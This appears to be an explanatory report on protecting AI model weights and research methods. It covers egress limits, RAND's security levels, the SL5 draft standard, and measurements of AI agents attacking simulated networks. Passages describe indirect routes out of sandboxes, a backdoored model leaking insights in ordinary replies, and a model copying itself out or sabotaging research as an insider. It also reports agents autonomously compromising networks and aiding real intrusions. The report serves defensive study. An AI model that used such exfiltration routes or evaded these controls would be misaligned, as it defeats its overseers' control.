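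The benefit Anthropic reported at the time was indirect. To limit outbound traffic, its engineers had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions. The company expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult for an intruder to remove the weights before anyone noticed, even after compromising much else. It added that it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step towards this.

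By February 2026, Anthropic was listing the limits first among ten notable controls for protecting weights. It said they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is a more modest claim than its aim the year before. The company also runs automatic tests, where appropriate, on changes to its infrastructure code, such as checking that two machines that should not exchange traffic cannot do so.

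Bandwidth limits were still among Anthropic's ten listed controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is on the company's second risk report. Anthropic had attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats and the names of the six from the public version, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have gaps.

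Anthropic's descriptions of the control in 2025 and February 2026 also omit the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. At 10 megabits a second, 3 terabytes would take four weeks, and at 1 gigabit a second less than seven hours. Keeping the rate secret is defensible, since knowing it would help a thief plan, but an external auditor could confirm that the limit is low enough without disclosing it. The company's account is good evidence that a large laboratory can operate with such limits, but not that they have stopped a theft, because Anthropic has described no attempt that they slowed.

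For small secrets, two of Anthropic's other controls are more useful. One rejects operations on sensitive resources unless the request comes from an approved network location, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's own machines. The other makes holders of powerful cloud accounts authenticate again every hour. Both are meant to make a credential worthless if it leaks. No equivalent exists for a research method, which can't be revoked once it leaks.

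### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND's report on algorithmic insights is mainly about this problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025, collected judgements from 20 experts in AI and security, and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six they added include watching someone's screen, getting researchers to reveal information in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know.

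Workshop participants found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. They said that something like the attention mechanism behind modern language models, one of the most important ideas in the field, could leak through an overheard phone call. Model weights are harder to steal because they are large, but insights often lack that protection. A large training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to take than a single idea, but even that fits in a few megabytes.

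The report proposes five security levels for insights, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists only the measures that restrict or monitor what leaves.

| Level | Attacker | Main outbound measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Detection of unusual transfers from research repositories | Minimal |
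| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Protective DNS, and a ban on sending sensitive insights over insecure channels | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Data-loss prevention, approved-site lists for research browsers, and limits on screen capture and removable drives | Noticeable |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Air-gapped production networks, file tainting, and no coding assistants that run outside the organisation | Severe |
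| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, with two people supervising physical transfers between the most sensitive areas | Severe |

The outbound measures get stricter, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put more weight on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. This applies least privilege to ideas and reduces what can leak through any one conversation, including conversations that don't happen over a network. At the fourth level, they also suggest giving different groups slightly different versions of a sensitive document. This lets the laboratory identify which group leaked it, but only after the leak has happened.

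A laboratory's own AI tools can undermine its internal access controls if they pass restricted material to employees who aren't authorized to see it. An attacker might also corrupt training data so that a model later collects insights and sends them out when triggered. A bandwidth limit would not stop the model from sending them as a few sentences in an ordinary reply.

A stolen insight is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit it. But a good training method can improve every later model the thief builds. These conclusions come from expert judgement and a review of past cases, not from counts of leaks, so the levels are better as a planning guide than a prediction of who would get in.

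### When the only approved service can reach the internet

A sandbox with a single approved destination may still have an indirect path to the internet if that destination is an internal service that is allowed to connect to the internet, as in the earlier example of the shared package store. The amount of data that can leave this way depends on how much the sandboxed program can influence what the service sends out.

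If an approved service fetches any address that a program gives it, the program effectively has internet access, even though the firewall's log shows only connections to that service.

A more careful design lets the service fetch from only one outside source, such as a public index of software packages. The program no longer chooses the destination, but it still chooses what the service requests. Each choice among a million packages can convey up to log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, to anyone who can observe the requests at the other end. Like a bandwidth limit, this design holds back weights but not credentials. A 100-byte credential contains 800 bits, so about 40 requests could be enough to leak it. A terabyte of weights would need about 400 billion requests, which would take almost 13 years at a thousand a second.

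The service closes the path if it downloads a fixed collection on its own schedule and its software works correctly. It then meets a condition computer scientists call noninterference, which means that the service sends exactly the same things to the outside whatever the program does. Even a service that downloads extra copies of popular packages would fail this condition, because the program can affect which packages are popular.

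Operators therefore have to judge an approved destination by what it can reach as well as who owns it. A reputable code-hosting site may publicly display whatever the program uploads. An internal chat system may fetch a preview of any posted link. A build service may run the program's code on a machine with fewer restrictions than the sandbox. None is malicious, and an operator could have good reasons to approve all of them.

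Even the configuration that Anthropic recommends to its testers, with one connection to the model, needs this check. If the model's interface offers web search, a program in the sandbox may be able to reach the web through it, so the tester has to switch that feature off. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for the autonomous coding agents most widely used inside the company included sandboxes with access to approved websites and some internal tools. The list of approved websites doesn't confine those agents if the tools can reach other sites. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* includes egress controls, along with sandboxes and virtual machines, in the area where its engineers have worked hardest and had many of their most surprising security failures.

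### What closing these paths costs researchers

The usual replacement for a service with internet access is an internal copy of approved packages, datasets and documentation, which someone has to maintain. If 500 researchers each need two unlisted packages a month and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each package, the reviews take 250 hours a month, the work of about one and a half full-time employees. Researchers probably lose more time than that waiting for approval, because a researcher may lose a day over a package that turns out not to help. Security fixes can also arrive up to a week late if the laboratory refreshes the copy weekly.

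Researchers under pressure ask for exceptions to egress controls, which reopen indirect paths out of the network. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as continuing work. Giving each exception an expiry date helps because forgotten exceptions then end automatically.

Stricter isolation takes away tools that many engineers now depend on. An air-gapped team can't use a coding assistant that runs on another company's servers, and must carry in every new paper and dataset. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that such measures are costly but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption, which depends on what a laboratory has to lose.

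Some work can't be done offline. A test of how well an agent researches a question on the live web would measure something different if an allowlist restricted the agent's access. For tests of this kind on its unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run if the model acts outside its permitted scope. Without a filter to block harmful actions, the operator relies on noticing them in time.

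## Security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

A control such as a sandbox, a bandwidth limit or a two-person approval rule can be called sufficient only against a specified attacker with a given amount of time, money and skill. For example, a bandwidth limit that stretches a theft over 30 days is enough to stop a thief whom the security team would notice within a week, but not an intelligence agency that can stay hidden for a year.

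General standards such as SP 800-53 leave most of that choice to each organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) accepts that this is reasonable when a company risks only its own money. But companies that choose alone can disagree widely about what good security is, which matters when a theft would also harm outsiders. RAND therefore proposed a common scale of five security levels, one for each of five classes of attacker. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage, stolen research methods or misuse of a model through its ordinary interface.

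### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes "operational capacity" categories and defines each by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Existing advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
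| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in various fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's legal powers | Leading state hacking groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

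The class describes the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so a capable group that puts little effort into a target counts as OC2. Insiders fit the scale awkwardly, because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has inside access. RAND put the two in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

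### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it had been used in a known real case, if several experts reported its use in secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely. One known case is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

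RAND then scored each class of attacker on each vector from 1 to 5, based on how likely one operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. A score of 1 means a likelihood of up to 20 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. An operation succeeds if it makes progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. Deceiving staff scores 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest classes and 4 for OC3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for every class up to OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

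Strength against one attack vector doesn't make up for weakness against another. Even an excellent sandbox doesn't protect a second copy of the weights that an engineer has left on a forgotten server. Isolation, least privilege and egress control address only some of the vectors. They can limit what a bribed employee can take, but they can't stop an armed break-in at the data centre.

### How far the scale rests on judgement

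The scores come mainly from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's drafts and then debated the results in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than calculated averages, and it overruled opinions that known cases contradicted.

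RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack, then adjusted the lists with the experts.

This method is defensible because most of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a count of known cases would make states look weaker than they are. But the experts agreed most about the weakest attackers. On the strongest, some thought that SL3 would be enough to stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued heatedly over limits on output, which SL4 and SL5 both depend on. Some considered these limits extremely useful and inexpensive, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

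The scores are also based on a victim at SL1, so they don't show how likely a laboratory at SL3 would be to withstand an attack by a crime syndicate.

### How the requirements tighten

Each security level has a definition and a benchmark. A system meets the definition of SL3 if it can likely withstand OC3 attackers. The benchmark is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed to achieve this. A company could therefore implement the whole SL3 benchmark and still not be at SL3, if OC3 attackers could get in. The table lists some of the measures in each benchmark. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

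| Level | Isolation | Access | Egress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mainly in a cloud provider's guarded data centres, with a commercial firewall | A few roles with limited permissions, and a log of access to the weights | Staff trusted to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant staff only, using hardware security keys | No unencrypted weights on public channels, and controls on stray copies |
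| SL3 | A few central stores, on machines with no less-secure uses | At most 20 people able to copy the weights, and two-person approval for changes to sensitive code | No direct reading of the weights, and automatic alerts for unusual traffic |
| SL4 | Physically separate systems behind simple, specialised hardware | No physical access for one or two people without further approval | A hardware cap on total output, such as 5 per cent of the weights' size a year |
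| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody works alone, and lost keys are unrecoverable | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network by any route, after review by several people |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed, and testers have to attack each layer separately.

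Researchers notice the biggest change at SL3, where they can no longer open the weights as an ordinary file. RAND suggests three replacements:

- functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's reply
- an environment where researchers can run any code they like, but whose total output stays below, say, 1 per cent of the weights' size a year
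- an isolated room where they can work freely but can't bring storage devices in or out

Many existing tools for debugging and studying models fit none of these, because they give the user the whole file.

Some of the numbers look less strict when compared with the size of a model. RAND advises operators to set output caps as if a thief needed no more than a tenth of the file, since a compressed or partial copy may still be dangerous. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes. The SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes a year over the network, while the SL5 ceiling, which also counts disks and paper, allows 600 gigabytes a year. An SL5 laboratory must still keep the SL4 cap on its network connections, but it relies more on the reviewers than on the ceiling to control what staff physically remove. Because the ceiling is fixed, it becomes more useful as models grow.

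SL4 goes beyond older standards: controls equivalent to FedRAMP's high baseline are only one item on its list. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It also judged that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### A standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page from the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges that current best practice does not reach SL5. It predicts that, on the present path, AI systems will automate AI research before any laboratory reaches that level.

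The task force's draft standard, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in the version updated that June, drawn from ten of SP 800-53's twenty families. The aim is for laboratories to be able to withstand OC5 operations by 2028 or 2029 if they choose, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues are considering a laboratory close to fully automating its research. They argue that by then the best models' value would come increasingly from use inside the laboratory and less from customers.

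The 43 SL5 controls written so far focus on measures that take years to prepare. A laboratory can change a firewall rule in an afternoon, but it can't easily add radio shielding to a finished building. Chipmakers need years to develop new security features, so a laboratory has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Staff vetting programmes also take time to build. The controls therefore cover only part of SL5, and a laboratory that implemented all of them would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

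The draft tries to combine strict isolation with useful work in the enclaves that hold the weights. Staff can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. When a model designs a research experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment on the wider isolated network, while the weights stay inside. The enclave only needs to send out small items such as plans and results, so its hardware bandwidth cap can be low enough to make stealing the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt.

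This works only while the weights are much larger than the output that researchers need. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls if that stops being true. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies before the replies leave the enclave. Any system that monitors that reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

The draft uses the cap to meet SC-7(10), NIST's optional control on exfiltration. But it sets no maximum rate, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question, and, like NIST, it doesn't specify the interval between tests. The company's security chief would also certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge doubt about whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

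They count a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. The first version contains no measures specifically for such a model, on the grounds that defences against states largely cover it too. This holds for the bandwidth cap and the enclaves, which restrict a model as much as a spy, but much less for personnel security, because background interviews and the threat of prosecution have no obvious equivalent for a model.

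### Cost, speed and doubt

Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doesn't expect companies to pay for this alone, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo proposes that the US government fund the research and lead the construction, starting with small prototypes. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also want the government to treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

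Nevo and the task force both stress that they are creating an option, which slows nobody down until somebody uses it. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it depends on a laboratory knowing when to act. If the switch takes six months, managers have to recognise the danger six months ahead, and switching can't recover weights stolen in the meantime.

The advocates concede much of the objection that strict security would slow research. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Government clearances take too long, many of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens, and engineers don't want to move to remote data centres. Thiergart proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary. The draft standard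 does this with company-run vetting and a wider network outside the enclaves, where researchers can experiment more freely. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. According to RAND, the restricted interfaces that begin at SL3 would ease this conflict.

Serving customers is harder to reconcile with SL5. In 2025, Thiergart listed whether it could continue at all as an open question. RAND suggests storing the weights in tamper-proof devices that can run a model but never release it, though it knew of no such device. The draft standard provides only for internal use. A laboratory that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to keep a less protected copy elsewhere, which attackers would likely target first.

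Some of RAND's experts doubt that any system can resist a state. Nevo accepts that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against the most capable states' priority operations. Thiergart argues for trying anyway because strong security makes attacks much more expensive and gains time, even though no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely. RAND's definition of SL5 is similarly cautious, requiring only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most priority operations by the most capable states. These arguments justify spending money on security, but they don't refute the sceptics, and nobody can do that until somebody builds an SL5 system and a capable team attacks it.

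### The levels that laboratories aim for

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists the attackers it is meant to stop rather than using RAND's numbered security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list, which includes criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most such attackers' attempts to steal model weights. This is close to SL3 and excludes states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expects to need protection against states later, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The evaluation criticises the company for setting no quantitative threshold for its security.

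Google DeepMind's targets were lower, according to Nevo, who examined version 2.0 of its safety framework. For models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, the company planned to reach SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no commitment to any concrete security measure in OpenAI's 2025 framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was arguing for stronger security, and companies can do more than their frameworks promise.

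These documents set targets, but only outside estimates exist of the levels laboratories have actually reached. In May 2025, Thiergart offered a personal guess that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

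The two estimates agree fairly well and suggest slow progress over a year and a half. But they may draw on the same few specialists, and neither gives evidence that outsiders can check. If they are right, the best-known laboratories can keep out most criminals but not a determined state. RAND designed its scale around theft of model weights, so a laboratory's level doesn't establish how well it contains the agents it tests.

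### When an attacker can rent skill

RAND's scale combines money, people, skill and infrastructure into a single ranking, which works as long as attackers with more of one also have more of the others. Until recently, someone who wanted the work of ten experienced hackers had to find and pay ten of them. AI agents could provide that work without the staff or budget it used to require. RAND warned that its scores described what was feasible in 2024 and that some might change substantially, and Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources.

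The class definitions roughly indicate how cheap agents would have to be for an attacker to match the labor of the next class up. Ten professionals working for six months put in about 10,000 hours, which an attacker with OC2's $10,000 could afford at $1 an hour. A hundred people working for a year put in about 200,000 hours, which OC3's $1 million would buy at $5 an hour. If agents did comparable work at those prices, a laboratory that had chosen SL2 because it expected only lone hackers to attack it would face as much work as a crime syndicate could put in.

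Cheap labour also lets attackers make more attempts. RAND's scores apply to a single operation, and an attack with a 10 per cent chance of success gets the lowest score. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. RAND also considered how many zero-days attackers have. It chose two independent layers for SL3 to withstand attackers who occasionally have a zero-day, and four for SL4 because states probably have many. A criminal whose agents could find zero-days cheaply would resemble a state in this respect, whatever the criminal's budget.

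In other respects the same criminal would still be far from OC4. Agents can't supply a state's legal power to intercept communications or the access an intelligence service has built up over decades, and they are little help in getting a spy through an in-person job interview. To account for rented skill, a laboratory would therefore have to rescore each of the 38 vectors, and keep doing so as agents improve, rather than move every attacker up one class.

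## What changes when the attacker is an AI agent

To reassess a defence against agents, an operator has to know what agents can do. People who warn about them usually claim that agents make each attempt cheaper and faster, work continuously and in parallel, share what they learn and find previously unknown flaws. There is good evidence on cost and skill, which governments now measure, but little on how agents perform when defenders respond to the attack.

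### The UK's simulated networks

The most useful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. The first two were easy targets because the model starts with a foothold inside the network and nobody tries to stop it. "The Last Ones" simulates a small company with about 20 machines in four network segments, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, though an earlier paper estimated 14. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

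That paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models had finished the range within months.

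AISI then built Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automatic security software on the machines. The designers left no deliberate way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The model starts with a network connection and no credentials for the company's systems. AISI tells it to take control of the research domain and gives it no other guidance.

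AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs for the newer model, and TechInformed reports the result for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

| Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
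| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing The Last Ones. The stronger defences of Zero Energy stopped it every time. Hardening a network therefore made a difference until OpenAI's next generation of models arrived.

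AISI attached several caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block such work. One Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. No security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to alarms. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike nearly every AI laboratory.

A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which segmentation should have prevented. Zero Energy is strong evidence that the newest models can defeat a well-hardened network with nobody watching it, but because of this mistake it isn't a clean test of correctly configured segmentation.

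AISI also keeps a set of shorter tasks, each rated by how long a human expert needs to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing roughly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend and solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the set can barely measure these models' abilities.

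### The price of an attempt

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Zorz. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. An attacker with the $10,000 that RAND allots to a lone professional hacker could pay for about 60 runs at the $168 median.

Weaker models can be cheaper still. AISI puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the price of a run can understate the cost of a successful attack, because the attacker also pays for failed runs. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, each success costs ten times the price of a run on average. If it never gets past a necessary step, paying for more runs won't help.

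Open-weight models matter here because no company can monitor their users or cut them off, and anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards. AISI found that the best of them performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. Because the gap varies, operators can't count on a fixed number of months to prepare before open-weight models match the newest closed ones.

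These prices cover only computing. A real attacker also needs accounts and servers, and loses some of them whenever a target or an AI company notices the attack.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Anthropic published two reports in 2025 on people who used its models for intrusions. The first, in August, described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The agent let one person do work that would normally have needed a team, and it helped decide which data to take and how much to demand.

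In its November report, Anthropic attributed a spying campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that Anthropic's own model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber services, treats the campaign as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to operating by itself. But the campaign succeeded against only a handful of its targets. The model sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results, which offset some of the labour it saved. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't verify its estimate of the model's share of the work.

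Across 2025, such cases were exceptions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and traces the vast majority of intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. The report's data predates the models that solved the UK ranges. By August 2026, a month after the intrusion at Hugging Face, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country, according to Booz Allen.

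### Speed, and the noise that comes with it

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. In 14 days, GPT-6.2 Astra could finish about 20 consecutive runs of median length on Zero Energy, so if a security team takes days to notice an agent, the agent will usually have finished by then.

Some attacks have sped up for reasons other than AI. Kutscher also reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This requires planning but not AI.

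Agents may also be easier to notice than people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, cites the NCSC's March 2026 observation that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, also found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. Both findings predate GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy doesn't show whether they still hold, because nobody there was responding to the warnings.

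### From disclosure to attack

Once somebody publishes a flaw, attackers can use it against every operator that hasn't installed the fix. The mean time-to-exploit is the average gap between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack. Guo and Tomlinson write that it "has decreased by more than 1,000 since 2018", but they omit the unit. They cite the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks this gap.

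Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a mean time to exploit of 830 days for flaws from 2018, 21 days for 2025 and 2.4 days for 2026, as of May. The missing unit can't be days, because a mean of 830 days can't fall by 1,000 days and still be 2.4. "1,000 times" is plausible, but 830 divided by 2.4 is only about 350, and a factor of 1,000 would need a 2026 mean below 20 hours. The mean may have passed through that range around July, when NIST published the draft, because *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) quotes minus 23 hours in August. A negative mean implies that attacks come before publication on average, and it makes a ratio meaningless.

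The starting figure is also suspect, because the Clock often uses the date when a catalogue listed a flaw as exploited, and the US government's catalogue opened only in November 2021. If attackers used a 2018 flaw within a week but the catalogue added it three years later, the gap looks like three years. The Clock tries to correct this with dates from a database of attack code, but Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, still considers the trend mostly a product of skewed data. Jericho works on a competing database, which counts 89 zero-days for 2024, compared with the Clock's 320.

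The newest figure errs in the other direction. In May, the 2026 mean was based on 44 flaws, and Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges that recent years look too fast because slow attacks haven't happened yet. This bias can turn a positive mean negative, although Gerlach argues that it can't. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 10 days before publication, and four others 5 days before, on the day, 30 days after and 300 days after. The mean is 63 days, but a mean calculated a week after publication includes only the first three flaws and comes to minus 5 days.

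Other organisations measure different gaps. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the starting point of Google's series. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue.

| Source | Earlier mean | Later mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | 830 days (2018) | 21 days (2025) |
| Google, from Help Net Security and Kutscher | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
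| Rapid7 | 61 days | 28.5 days |

All three show a fall, but Google's is 70 days rather than more than 800. The Clock's mean was already down to 53 days for 2024, so most of its fall came before capable agents existed. These figures are a good reason to install fixes quickly, but poor evidence of what AI has changed.

The share of flaws that attackers use on or before the day of publication matters more for the three controls, because operators usually can't patch those flaws in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* puts the share at almost 30 per cent for 2025, up from 24 per cent, using data from the security firm VulnCheck. Some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories, so not all were zero-days. The Clock puts the 2025 share at 54 per cent, but it groups flaws by the year in their identifiers, whereas VulnCheck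 counts every flaw first seen in use that year, including old ones. On either count, isolation and least privilege often have to limit the damage before a fix is available.

### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

In the Zero Energy range, the successful models found routes that the designers had not planted. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which models had not done on any earlier range. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill from finding one. The Decoder reports that in the joint UK and US test, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

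Gerlach, whose company sells software testing, also cites Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft, researchers whose agents found more than 100 exploitable flaws in Windows drivers in 30 days, at about $4 per flaw. Dinkin and Kraft write on the Clock's website that they reported 15 critical flaws to eight manufacturers, and that one was patched. If these results are typical, agents will find flaws much faster than manufacturers fix them, and attackers will have a growing number of unpatched flaws to choose from.

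### Persistence, parallel work and shared discoveries

A bored human intruder moves on to an easier target, but an agent continues for as long as somebody pays for it. AISI's paper on the first two ranges found that every tenfold increase in the token budget added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the operator. *AgentCyberRange* found in June 2026 that results varied a lot between runs, which is a reason to run an agent several times. It also found that agents still struggled with long chains of steps, but this weakness has faded for the best models. GPT-6 Astra worked on Zero Energy for a median of 42.6 hours and succeeded.

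Because an agent is software, an attacker can run many copies at once. Sixty runs of 15.4 hours take 38 days in sequence, but less than a day in parallel if the attacker rents enough computing power. Copies that all attack one network will also produce more detectable activity than a single copy.

The evidence is weakest on shared discoveries. If one copy finds a forgotten key, it can write the location in a shared file, and every other copy can start from there. Human teams do the same at meetings. AISI reports its range runs as separate attempts, so they don't measure what a group of agents would gain by pooling results.

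### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

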